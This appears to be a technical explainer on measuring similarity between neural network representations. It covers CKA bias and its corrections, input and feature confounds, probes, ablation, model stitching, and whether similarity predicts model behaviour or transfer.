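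- XᵀX has p diagonal entries, each a sum of n squares and therefore close to n. Its other p² − p entries behave like those of YᵀX. This makes ‖XᵀX‖² about pn² + p²n, or pn(n + p), and the same goes for ‖YᵀY‖².

CKA ≈ np² / ( pn(n + p) ) = p / (n + p)

For two sets of random activations from 1,000 neurons each, CKA is about 0.91 with 100 inputs and 0.09 with 10,000. The first value is high because random activation vectors lie nearly at right angles to each other when neurons far outnumber inputs. The tables of pairwise similarities between inputs, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, then both have large values on the diagonal, which holds each input's similarity to itself, and small values elsewhere. CKA counts the matching diagonals as agreement.

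Real layers vary more along some directions than others, so for them the same calculation gives the formula with the participation ratio (the effective number of dimensions) in place of p. A layer of 1,000 neurons with a participation ratio of 20 would have a chance CKA of about 0.17 on 100 inputs. Using the layer's width as p therefore gives roughly the highest chance CKA it could have.

The bias also hides real differences in similarity. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove that when two random representations share part of their signal, the measured CKA for any fixed number of inputs approaches 1 as the layers get wider. If the shared signal accounts for half of each neuron's variance, CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs, but extending the calculation above gives a measured value of approximately (0.25n + p)/(n + p).

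| Inputs, with 1,000 neurons | CKA of unrelated representations | CKA when the true value is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.909 | 0.932 |
| 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.625 |
| 10,000 | 0.091 | 0.318 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.257 |

### Removing the small-sample bias

Since the trouble lies in the diagonals, the standard correction leaves them out. Linear CKA is a ratio built from a quantity that statisticians call the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Let K and L be XXᵀ and YYᵀ with their diagonals set to zero, kᵢ and lᵢ the sums of their rows, and ΣK and ΣL the sums of all their entries. The unbiased estimator is

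HSICᵤ(K, L) = 1/(n(n − 3)) · [ Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + ΣK · ΣL / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2/(n − 2) · Σᵢ kᵢlᵢ ]

debiased CKA = HSICᵤ(K, L) / √( HSICᵤ(K, K) · HSICᵤ(L, L) )

The first term in the square brackets adds up the products of corresponding entries, and the other two terms do the centring. For unrelated representations the result is close to 0 and can be slightly negative.

Kornblith and colleagues added this correction in an updated version of their paper, but researchers have continued to publish uncorrected scores. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe examine the consequences in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. They compared two convolutional networks with brain recordings of people looking at photographs. Brain data are especially prone to the bias because recordings are expensive, so studies use few inputs. Their functional MRI data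 covered 720 images.

As a control, Murphy and colleagues shuffled the recordings so that each network response was matched with the brain's response to a different picture. Ordinary CKA fell only slightly for the MRI data and not at all for magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records magnetic fields outside the head. It was also high when random numbers replaced the recordings. Debiased CKA was about zero for the random and shuffled data and slightly positive for MRI data in the correct order. It also reproduced a known pattern in which early visual areas resemble early network layers and later areas resemble later layers. It showed no match for MEG, though Murphy and colleagues expect that cleaner recordings might reveal one.

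Gröger and colleagues turn the shuffling control into a correction that works for any measure. They shuffle the rows of Y at least 200 times, compute the score each time, and take a threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

s_cal = max( 0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ) )

In the table's first row, using the chance score of 0.909 as τ brings 0.932 back to 0.25. The actual threshold is a little above the average chance score, so the calibrated score is slightly lower. In tests on artificial data, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA. Calibration can also be applied to measures without their own correction, such as Procrustes distance, whose bias likewise grows with p/n.

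Measures that count shared neighbours need much less correction. Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) is the average share of an input's k nearest neighbours that two representations have in common. With n inputs, its expected value for unrelated representations is k/(n − 1), whatever their width, which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs.

### Inputs that resemble each other to begin with

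Neither correction removes similarity that comes from the inputs. Two photographs with nearly the same pixels will produce similar activations in the first layer of almost any network, trained or not. Every network's table of pairwise similarities therefore partly reflects the similarities among the inputs, which raises the CKA or RSA score between any two networks. Shuffling the rows breaks this shared pattern, so the shuffled baseline lacks it and the calibrated score still includes it as real agreement.

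Cui, Kumar and colleagues measured the effect in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a pretrained ResNet-18 image classifier. The first layers of the random networks had a CKA of 0.99. The original network and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 had a CKA of only 0.95, although they should share many low-level features.

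To correct for this, Cui and colleagues compute a table K⁰ of similarities among the raw inputs and subtract as much of it as a linear regression can explain:

K′ = K − αK⁰, with α = Σᵢⱼ K⁰ᵢⱼKᵢⱼ / Σᵢⱼ (K⁰ᵢⱼ)²

They did this for both networks and computed CKA from the remainders, after an adjustment that removed negative eigenvalues. The random pair's score fell to 0.43 and the related pair's to 0.72, so the pairs were in the expected order. However, the demonstration used only 20 images and the ordinary CKA estimator, so small-sample bias may account for part of the scores.

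In a larger test, Cui and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 test set to compare a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They checked whether these pairs scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, every pair did under corrected CKA. Under ordinary CKA, either none or 28 per cent did, depending on how the random networks were made. From the fifth block onwards, almost none did under either version. Cui and colleagues suggest that the later layers really do differ because the two datasets contain different kinds of objects.

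The correction mattered most when the inputs came from different sources. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a language model on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian text and compared each copy with the original model. They expected copies trained on languages less like English to differ more from the original. The rank correlation between similarity to English and CKA was −0.36 before the correction and 0.92 after, though with only four languages. For image classifiers that differed only in random seed, the correlation between CKA and out-of-distribution accuracy barely changed, from 0.139 to 0.145.

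Subtracting input similarity from the table assumes that it adds linearly, which is less plausible in deep layers. It also changes what the score measures. Two networks that both preserve similarities among pixels have that in common, and if a behaviour depends on it, the subtraction removes a genuine match.

### Features that vary together

Systems that use different features can look identical if those features go together in the comparison inputs. Suppose one system represents only whether an object is round and another only whether it is red. Each feature is present in half of the inputs. If a share q of the inputs are either both round and red or neither, the correlation between the features is 2q − 1. With many inputs, linear CKA and RSA with Euclidean distance both come to approximately

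(2q − 1)²

When the two features agree on 95 per cent of the inputs (q = 0.95), the score is 0.81. On a second set of inputs, where the features are independent and q is 0.5, the score falls to 0, although neither system has changed. If each system sorts objects by its own feature, the systems disagree on 5 per cent of the first set and half of the second, so comparing their outputs on the first set would also miss most of the difference.

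*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* cites work by Dujmović and colleagues (2023) on how representational similarity analysis (RSA) with a limited dataset can fail to distinguish systems that compute different functions. This can happen when the features the systems use are correlated in the dataset, as many features are in natural photographs and sentences. A dataset in which these features vary independently can separate the systems, but a researcher has to know which features to vary.

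Even without a known confound, the choice of inputs can change how alike models appear. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compares 16 language models on several sets of sentences. The average RSA between models was 0.48 across a varied set, 0.33 within groups of sentences that had the same grammatical form but different words and meanings, and 0.52 within groups of prompts that set the same task in different words. Wu and Khosla point out that varied sentences mostly differ in topic, so a score on them mainly measures whether models separate topics in similar ways.

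### Features that take up more than their share

Even when the features in the inputs are independent, one of them can dominate the score. *Learned feature representations* describes networks that received 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The easy feature took up about ten times as much variance as the hard one.

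Lampinen, Chan and Hermann checked that both features controlled behaviour. By shifting the activations along the direction associated with one feature, they could reverse the network's answer about that feature for every test input without changing its answers about the other. The hard feature needed a smaller shift. When they kept only the two largest principal components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one was at chance until they kept at least four components.

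The training data also affect how much variance each feature takes up. Features present in 10 per cent of the training inputs took up less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them, although the networks learned both perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues link this to the order of learning too, since networks tend to learn common features earlier. In transformers, features that the model had to report earlier in its output usually took up more variance. So did features with more possible values. For example, which noun is the subject has more possible values than whether that noun is singular or plural.

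Part of the gap comes from how the variance is counted. A network can build the hard feature from various combinations of its four inputs, and these intermediate results also take up variance. When Lampinen, Chan and Hermann included every pattern of the four inputs in the count, the gap disappeared for a network trained on the hard feature first, but not for one that had learned both features together.

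Networks sometimes represent a hard feature more strongly than an easy one, so researchers can't assume that easy features are always overrepresented. In images of single objects, residual networks represented shape more strongly than colour, even though colour was easier and they learned it first. Small networks trained with moderate dropout (randomly switching off neurons) and Adam, a common optimiser, also represented the hard feature slightly more strongly.

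Choosing the comparison inputs carefully can partly solve this problem. If all the inputs share the same value of the dominant feature, centring removes that feature's contribution, and the score can show whether two networks represent the weaker feature similarly. This again requires knowing which feature to hold constant.

### Whether large models converge

These distortions matter for a prominent claim about AI models. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. They reported that better language models had representations more similar to those of vision models.

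Gröger and colleagues repeated the test with 1,024 pairs of images and texts. They gave the images to vision models from five families and the texts to language models from three, which made 204 model pairs. The ratio of layer width to the number of inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8. For unrelated Gaussian representations, chance CKA would be 0.16 at the lowest ratio and 0.89 at the highest. Since more capable models are usually wider, this bias alone could make similarity appear to grow with capability.

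Depth adds another bias. Following Huh and colleagues, they compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the highest score. Deeper models offer more layer pairs and so more opportunities for a high score by chance. If the chance scores have mean μ and spread σ, the expected maximum over M pairs is at most

μ + Cσ√(log M)

where C is a constant. Calibrating each pair of layers separately does not solve this, because the maximum still comes from the luckiest pair. Gröger and colleagues therefore shuffle the inputs in the same way for all layers, record the maximum for each shuffle, and compare the real maximum with those.

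Calibration reduced the correlation between a language model's capability and its linear CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for mKNN, with ten neighbours per input, it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that emphasises small distances showed no similarity after calibration. The models' representations thus increasingly matched in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart those inputs are. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*. They found the same contrast between CKA and mKNN for video and text, but only with the larger video models.

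The correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 do not rule out some global convergence, and Gröger and colleagues say only that they find little evidence for it. The language models they tested, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA, date from 2022 and 2023, so the result may not hold for current models.

Two more papers find that the original evidence supports a weaker claim than the hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that Huh and colleagues showed a link between performance and similarity only for neighbour overlap. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) arrange criteria for agreement in a lattice. The hypothesis is about agreement at the top, while neighbour overlap is near the bottom, because representations can share neighbours without matching completely but cannot match completely without sharing neighbours.

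Wu and Khosla's language models agreed more on the overall arrangement of sentences than on close neighbours. Scores from a version of RSA that gives more weight to nearby pairs averaged about 0.10 when each sentence's neighbourhood covered 0.5 per cent of the set, 0.31 at 20 per cent, and 0.53 for all pairs. The lower scores for small neighbourhoods may be partly statistical, because nearby pairs differ little in distance and noise can easily change their order. These results are compatible with those of Gröger and colleagues, though they seem to point the other way. Wu and Khosla compared close and distant pairs within the same models, whereas Gröger and colleagues asked which kind of agreement grows with capability, and agreement about neighbours can grow while still being weak.

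Neither result shows that models with similar representations give similar answers. Gröger and colleagues relate similarity to the language model's capability, not to its individual answers.

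## Information that is present in a representation but not used

A similarity score reflects all the variation in a layer, whether or not it affects later layers. In network A, the earlier two-neuron example, a linear probe on the hidden layer can perfectly recover the difference between the two inputs, but the readout adds the inputs, so their difference never affects the output. Such information is *decodable*, meaning that a researcher can extract it from the activations, but the network does not *use* it, since changing it would not change the output.

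Researchers commonly use three tests. A linear probe shows whether information can be decoded from a representation. In ablation, researchers remove part of the representation and count how many answers change, which gives evidence about whether the network uses that part. Model stitching shows whether one network's later layers can work with another network's representation.

### Probes and ablation

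To ablate a direction, a researcher picks a unit vector v in the space of activations and removes the component along v from every activation vector h:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

The later layers then run as usual on h′, and the share of answers that change is called the flip rate.

In network A, the direction (0.71, −0.71) carries the difference between the inputs. Ablating it turns the activation (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5), but the readout still gives 1, and the other outputs don't change either. Ablating (0.71, 0.71), which carries the sum, turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5), and the output becomes 0 for every input. On the four inputs of the earlier table, linear CKA between the original and the ablated hidden layer is 0.71 in both cases. The score therefore cannot distinguish an ablation that leaves every output unchanged from one that sets them all to 0.

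A low flip rate does not prove that the network ignores the information. Suppose one neuron's activation is s + e and another's is e, where s is a signal and e is unrelated noise. A probe can recover s exactly by subtracting the second activation from the first, so the researcher ablates the direction (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons then carry s/2 + e, and later layers can still read the signal if the noise is small. Ablating one direction can also fail to remove a signal that the network encodes nonlinearly or computes again from other parts of the input.

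High flip rates can also mislead, because ablation may produce activations unlike any that the later layers received in training, and that alone may change the answers. Ablating the same number of random directions is a useful control.

### Joining two networks

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced model stitching in 2015. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak developed it in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), where they argue that it suits the study of representations better than similarity measures do. The sender supplies the early layers, the receiver supplies the later ones, and a small layer T, the stitch, connects them:

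stitched output = receiver's later layers( T( sender's early layers(input) ) )

Both halves stay frozen, so only T can change. T is usually a linear map plus a constant, which is meant to align the two representations without adding new computation. Bansal and colleagues report the *stitching penalty*, the stitched network's error minus the original receiver's error.

*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik et al., 2021) distinguishes two ways to fit T. *Task-loss matching* trains T so that the stitched network gives the correct labels or reproduces the receiver's usual outputs. These two targets gave very similar results. *Direct matching* fits T without using the outputs, by making T(sender's activations) as close as possible to the activations the receiver produces for the same input.

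In early work with task-loss matching, researchers stitched together networks trained on the same task under different settings with little loss of accuracy, which suggested that all successful networks arrive at functionally similar representations. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) then found that small convolutional networks also reached high accuracy when a late layer of the sender fed a much earlier layer of the receiver. They suspected that the stitch was producing activations that differed from the receiver's usual ones but led to similar results.

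Balogh and Jelasity (2024) tested this suspicion in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti) on CIFAR-10. For each layer, they checked whether a similarity measure rated the layer itself as the closest match within the same network. They then did the same across networks that differed only in their random starting weights, where the closest match should be the layer at the same position. The table gives the percentage of layers matched correctly.

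| Measure | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, ViT-Ti | Across networks, ResNet-18 | Across networks, ViT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching, accuracy | 63.8 | 24.2 | 35.3 | 10.0 |
| Direct matching, accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.4 | 11.9 |
| Direct matching, closeness of fit | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 25.2 |
| Linear CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 34.8 |
| Procrustes | 100 | 100 | 19.2 | 18.3 |
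| PWCCA | 100 | 100 | 12.5 | 8.3 |

Task-loss matching often rated a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself. The check counts this as an error even when the difference is tiny, but some of the other layers were very distant.

To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to recognise activations unlike those the network normally produces there. With task-loss matching, the detectors could separate the stitched activations completely from normal ones in most cases, even though the stitched networks were usually very accurate. This happened even for some layers stitched to themselves, although training had started from a stitch that changed nothing. With direct matching, the highly accurate stitched networks also had normal-looking activations.

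Task-loss matching can also succeed when the sender has no relevant information. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, coloured the backgrounds of handwritten digits, using a different colour for each digit. They trained one network to classify by shape and another by colour. When they stitched the colour network into the shape network, the combined network was more accurate than the shape network alone at every layer they tried.

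The colour network might have passed on some information about shape, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They used plain coloured images to train and test a stitch into a network that had seen only grey digits. That network classified grey digits with 99.0 per cent accuracy, and the stitched network classified the coloured images with 100 per cent accuracy. Stitching also worked when they replaced the sender's activations with random noise in ten clusters, one for each digit.

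Linear algebra helps explain the noise result. An unrestricted linear map plus a constant can send ten cluster centres to any ten targets, provided the centres span nine dimensions. The stitches in these experiments were more restricted, but they only had to produce ten activation patterns that the receiver happened to classify as the ten digits. A successful stitch shows that the sender separates the classes, but the receiver may get the right answers without any of the information it normally uses.

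Researchers disagree about what a failed stitch shows. Balogh and Jelasity consider task-loss matching suitable for showing a lack of functional similarity, but Smith and colleagues object that training may not have found a good enough map. Starting training from the direct-matching solution, as Balogh and Jelasity did, reduces that risk.

Direct matching can be too strict, because it treats every direction in the receiver's layer as equally worth reproducing. Network C from the earlier example keeps only the sum of its two inputs, so a linear map from its hidden layer can reproduce only half of the variance in A's. Yet A's readout still produces perfect outputs from the mapped activations. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) proposes a compromise in which the stitch is trained to reproduce the receiver's activations at the layers from the join to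 the last hidden layer. This gives less weight to directions that the later layers ignore, but still penalises a stitch that reaches the right answer through activations the receiver would not normally produce. The paper attributes the failures that Smith and colleagues found to ordinary stitching's disregard for which input changes each model ignores.

Balogh and Jelasity prefer direct matching, which they judge by the accuracy of the stitched network. In tests modelled on those of Ding and colleagues, its rank correlation with differences in probe accuracy was between 0.86 and 0.98 across two architectures and three datasets. The correlation for linear CKA ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, and for Procrustes it fell to about zero in one case. All the models were image classifiers, and much of the variation came from layer depth or deleted components, which are large differences.

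Theory also links similarity scores to stitching. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA, to derive a bound on a stitched network's error on new data. The paper suggests stitching from an untrained network to measure how much the stitch learns by itself, a control that would have exposed the noise result.

### Sixteen language models on 800 problems

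In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) used probes and ablation to ask whether language models with similar representations also reason alike. They tested 16 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 problems, 200 each from GSM8K (mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (everyday situations to complete). Most of the results concern the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, which form 91 pairs. They recorded the activations at the last token of each problem, before the model wrote anything, and computed linear CKA for each pair.

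| Comparison | Mean CKA |
|---|---|
| Problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved | 0.897 |
| Problems that at least 10 of the 14 models solved | 0.830 |
| Problems on which the two models gave different answers | 0.951 |
| Problems on which the two models gave the same answer | 0.906 |
| Layers before the "decision" layer | 0.875 |
| Layers after the "decision" layer | 0.274 |
| Untrained models | 0.864 |
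| Trained models, compared with the untrained ones | 0.612 |

The models' representations were most alike on the problems they failed. If similar representations reflected a shared way of solving problems, one would expect them to be most alike on the problems the models solved. The pattern also appeared when Usama and Chang added two models with about 70 billion parameters (0.901 against 0.839), and in four models without instruction tuning (0.962 against 0.827).

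Usama and Chang suggest that attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights the tokens of its input, explains why models' representations are more similar on problems that fewer models solve. In six models, attention was more diffuse on these problems, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.48 in magnitude. When attention spreads evenly over a problem, the models average over much the same words, so their representations differ less. Usama and Chang acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational.

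In mathematics the pattern reversed, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. CKA was higher on hard problems by 0.110 for science and 0.084 for misconceptions, but by only 0.007 for everyday situations. Usama and Chang argue that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways. Their argument resembles Yamins and Nayebi's claim that harder tasks have fewer solutions, but they offer it as a post hoc explanation that still needs independent testing.

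Small-sample bias could also explain some of this pattern, but probably not all of it. Ordinary CKA tends to be higher for smaller groups of inputs, so the bias would push both gaps in the observed direction if few of the science problems were hard and few of the mathematics problems were easy. But the overlap of nearest neighbours, which this bias barely affects, was also greater on hard problems (0.645) than on easy ones (0.584). And in the models without instruction tuning, the easy group had lower CKA even though it was smaller (100 problems against 173).

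The comparison by answers is less reliable. The two groups of problems vary in size and content from one pair of models to the next. A mathematics problem has far more possible wrong answers than a multiple-choice question, so the problems with different answers may include more mathematics. A different mix of problems can change CKA even if disagreement has no effect on it. The result does show that two models can have a CKA of 0.95 on a set of problems while giving different answers to every one of them.

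The drop from 0.875 to 0.274 is the largest effect, and 89 of the 91 pairs had a drop of more than 0.40. Usama and Chang define the decision layer as the first layer at which a linear probe can predict better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. Such a probe might only detect how hard the problem is, so the model may not have decided anything at that layer. "After" refers to later layers at the last input token, not to the text the model then writes.

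The size of the drop is also doubtful because the paper's figures seem inconsistent. The paper also gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. Likewise, trained models score 0.612 in the comparison with untrained ones but 0.83 to 0.90 on the hard and easy problems. Usama and Chang do not explain these differences.

Untrained models had greater neighbour overlap and higher CKA than trained ones. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their shared architecture and that training makes them less similar. Similarities among the inputs may also contribute, since the randomised image networks described earlier had a CKA of 0.99.

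### Whether the models use what they share

Usama and Chang next trained a linear probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to a second model's activations to predict the second model's success. The probe was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent when they shuffled the labels. But a baseline of always guessing the more common result would have been right 62.9 per cent of the time, so the probe added only about three percentage points. With the strongest regularisation they tried, its accuracy fell to 63 per cent, almost the same as the baseline. The probe beat the baseline for 78 of the 91 model pairs, so the shared signal is probably real but weak.

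To test whether the models used this signal, Usama and Chang ablated the directions the probe relied on. Only 1.5 per cent of answers changed. That is about one answer, because the test used the five problems that all 14 models had solved, giving at most 70 answers. A second test used problems that at least ten models had solved, and covered eight models with 60 to 100 problems each. On average, 5.5 per cent of a model's answers changed, with a range of 3 to 7 per cent.

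Usama and Chang call the shared information *epiphenomenal*, meaning that it accompanies the models' answers without causing them. The ablation does not support so broad a claim, because the ablated directions predict whether a model will be right, not which answer it will give. A model can work out an answer without using any estimate of its own success. The low flip rate suggests that the models make little use of such an estimate, but they may still rely heavily on other information they share, such as what the question asks.

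The ablation could also miss a signal that is spread beyond a few linear directions or encoded nonlinearly, a limitation that Usama and Chang mention. They did change answers by switching off single attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens. Switching off the most influential head changed between 20 and 63 per cent of the answers, depending on the model. This shows that a small part of a model can have a large effect on its answers, but it does not show where the correctness signal is, because removing a whole head disturbs much else.

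### Evidence that similarity carries information about behaviour

Other studies of language models have found that similarity scores do predict behaviour, at least on average. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, had 23 models play games in all 276 possible pairs, including each model with itself. They measured CKA on texts unrelated to the games. CKA averaged over all pairs of layers ranged from 0.106 to 0.92.

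In one game, a model chose a secret word and gave a one-word hint, and its partner tried to guess the word. In a regression that controlled for each model's general ability, the most similar pairs guessed about 66 per cent more words than the least similar pairs. When CKA rose from 0 to 1, players earned about 35 per cent more in a game about contributing to a common fund and about 30 per cent more in one about dividing a dollar. The gain was only 4.5 per cent in a game where players had to guess two-thirds of their average guess. The one optimal strategy in that game is always to choose zero, whoever the partner is.

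Pairs of models with more similar representations were also less inventive. When two models brainstormed together before each wrote a haiku, an increase in CKA from 0 to 1 was associated with about 3.4 fewer distinct poems out of ten. The quality of the writing showed no trend with CKA.

In the two money games, CKA still predicted earnings after Potter and colleagues controlled for how much the players' choices differed, but in the number game it no longer predicted the score. The main results also held after they controlled for differences in general knowledge. They then controlled for whether the two models were identical, belonged to the same family, shared a tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) or differed in size. CKA remained the strongest predictor of cooperation, but moving from the least to the most similar pair raised the outcome by only 0.06 standard deviations.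 Pooling games with very different scores may have made this effect look smaller than it is.

The study therefore offers evidence that a score computed on unrelated text can predict how two models interact, but it does not show that the shared representations cause the cooperation. Potter and colleagues suggest that CKA may reflect properties that are hard to measure directly, such as overlap in training data. The link was strongest for the first third of the layers, which they attribute to a shared understanding of words.

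Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, compared the behaviour of eight models with their own hidden layers, using 5,000 common nouns. In one task, the model was given a noun and 16 candidate words and chose the two most closely related to the noun. In the other, it freely named five words associated with the noun. From more than 17 million trials, they calculated how similarly each model responded to each pair of nouns, then used RSA to correlate these similarities with those between the nouns' representations.

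| What they compared with a model's hidden layers | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Average of the other models' hidden layers | 0.74 |
| The model's own choices among candidates | 0.43 |
| FastText, a set of ready-made word vectors | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |

A correlation of 0.43 means that choices and representations share about 18 per cent of their variance. The other models' hidden layers predicted a model's representations much better than its own choices did. Schiekiera and colleagues first predicted a model's similarities from those other models and two sets of ready-made word representations, which together explained 57 per cent of the variance. Adding the model's choices raised this by only about two percentage points.

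Part of the gap may come from how behaviour was measured. Both tasks used similar numbers of responses, but choosing from a list tests every pair of nouns, whereas free association yields scattered words with little overlap. A low correlation between representation and behaviour can therefore mean that the behavioural test was too sparse to detect what the model represents.

Wu and Khosla identified distinctions that matter for correct answers and tested whether the similarity between models depends on them, though they did not measure behaviour. They compared the pairwise distances between original sentences in one model with the distances between original and altered sentences in a second model. If the altered sentences have nearly the same positions as the originals in the second model, the RSA score hardly changes.

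Changing the logic of sentences, for example from "nobody is riding the bicycle" to "a person is riding the bicycle", reduced the similarity score between models from 0.43 to 0.18. Scrambling the words in another set of sentences reduced it from 0.47 to 0.22, while paraphrasing them reduced it only to 0.44. The similarity therefore reflects more than which words occur. Changing the logic also replaces some words, but Wu and Khosla point out that the effect grows through the middle layers, which differences in wording alone would not explain.

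By contrast, the score barely changed when "the president advised the doctor" became "the doctor advised the president", although the correct answer to "Who gave the advice?" changes from the president to the doctor. The models may still represent this distinction along directions with little variance. A probe could find it there, and an ablation could test whether the models' answers depend on it.

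## Predicting transfer and generalisation from similarity

Researchers often want to predict how well a network will perform after it learns a new task, or on data unlike its training data. A similarity score is attractive here because it takes far less computation than the extra training. In the master's thesis *Are the proposed similarity metrics also a measure of functional similarity?*, Yellapragada (2020) points out that if similar representations guaranteed similar abilities on later tasks, engineers could group networks by similarity and test only one from each group. But Yellapragada found no strict relation between CKA and the similarity of outputs, in either image classifiers or reinforcement-learning agents, and even trained pairs of networks with very similar features and opposing outputs.

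### Why a weight update depends on the error too

The last layer of a classifier multiplies the activation vector a by a weight matrix W, which gives one score per class, and converts the scores into probabilities p. The error vector is e = p − y, where y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the last layer is the product of the two vectors:

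∂(loss)/∂W = e aᵀ

If the network takes a small training step of size η on one example, with activation a₁ and error e₁, the loss on a second example changes by approximately

−η · (a₁ · a₂) · (e₁ · e₂)

A measure that compares only representations can account for the first dot product but not the second. Suppose a network has four outputs (cat, dog, car and ship) and receives a photograph of a cat sitting on a car. One task is to choose between cat and dog, and another is to choose between car and ship. In each task, the network ignores the other two outputs and, before training, gives each of the two possible answers a probability of 0.5.

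| Task | Correct label | Error for (cat, dog, car, ship) | Dot product with the first row's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | cat | (−0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 0.5 |
| Cat or dog, with the labels swapped | dog | (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) | −0.5 |
| Car or ship | car | (0, 0, −0.5, 0.5) | 0 |

The activations are the same in all three rows, but if we consider only the last layer, a step on the first task increases the second task's loss and leaves the third's unchanged.

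### Sweeney's theorem

Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, turns this observation into a theorem about similarity measures. He compares two tasks by their *Fisher alignment*. For each task, he writes the gradient of every example as a vector g and averages the matrices ggᵀ to get a matrix F. The alignment is the cosine between the two tasks' matrices:

alignment = ⟨F₁, F₂⟩ / ( ‖F₁‖ · ‖F₂‖ )

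For the last layer, the numerator is the average of (a₁ · a₂)² (e₁ · e₂)² over pairs of examples, one from each task, so it combines the similarity of the activations with that of the errors.

The theorem covers every measure that uses only representations. For any such measure, there are two tasks that have identical representations of the comparison inputs but a last-layer alignment of 0. Each task has an alignment of 1 with itself. The measure receives the same pair of matrices whether it compares the first task with the second or with itself, so it gives the same score both times. Therefore, no formula can convert CKA into Fisher alignment.

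The proof extends the last row of the table to whole tasks. Each task has its own block of outputs and gives every output outside the block a probability of 0. The errors on two examples from different tasks therefore never overlap, so e₁ · e₂ is always 0. Sweeney tested partial overlap by keeping the representations fixed and varying the share of labels that two tasks had in common. CKA stayed at 1.000, while the alignment fell from 0.79 with full overlap to 0.35 with half and 0.06 with none.

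The theorem applies only to the last layer, and only to tasks with a common set of outputs, such as the shared vocabulary of a family of language models. Without a common set, the product e₁ · e₂ has no meaning. Training usually changes earlier layers as well, and an engineer may replace the last layer, so training on one task could still improve performance on another even if their alignment is 0.

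Fisher alignment is also only a proxy for transfer. Because it squares the dot products, it cannot distinguish updates in the same direction from updates in opposite directions. The first two rows of the table have an alignment of 1, although training on either task worsens performance on the other.

### Choosing source data for a language model

Sweeney tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Alignment matrices for so many outputs would be too large to store, so his method, FisherSketch, estimates the alignment from a compressed summary of each task. He fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and checked whether he could use each score to pick the source task that most helped a target task.

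One experiment changed only the answer words. Every prompt ended with "The answer is", and the model had to continue with one of two words, meaning true or false. There were six such pairs: Yes/No, True/False, Correct/Wrong, Right/Wrong, Positive/Negative and a reversed pair in which "No" meant true. The activations at the end of the prompt were identical for all six pairs, because the model computes them before it receives the answer. For each pair, the experiment tested whether the scores predicted the best source among the other five, on three datasets with three random seeds each.

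| Score | Best source chosen |
|---|---|
| Similarity of activations | 20% (chance) |
| FisherSketch | 66.7% |
| Similarity of errors alone | 72.2% |

Activation similarity was the same for every candidate, so it could not do better than chance. The errors contained all the useful information, so they did at least as well alone as when combined with activation similarity.

Sweeney was testing his own method, in a setting designed to make activations useless. The choice was also easier than it sounds, because four of the six pairs share a word with another pair. In the one run for which the paper lists every value, the error similarity was 0.91 between Yes/No and its reverse, 0.30 between Correct/Wrong and Right/Wrong, and at most 0.02 for all other combinations. Matching pairs by shared words might have worked about as well.

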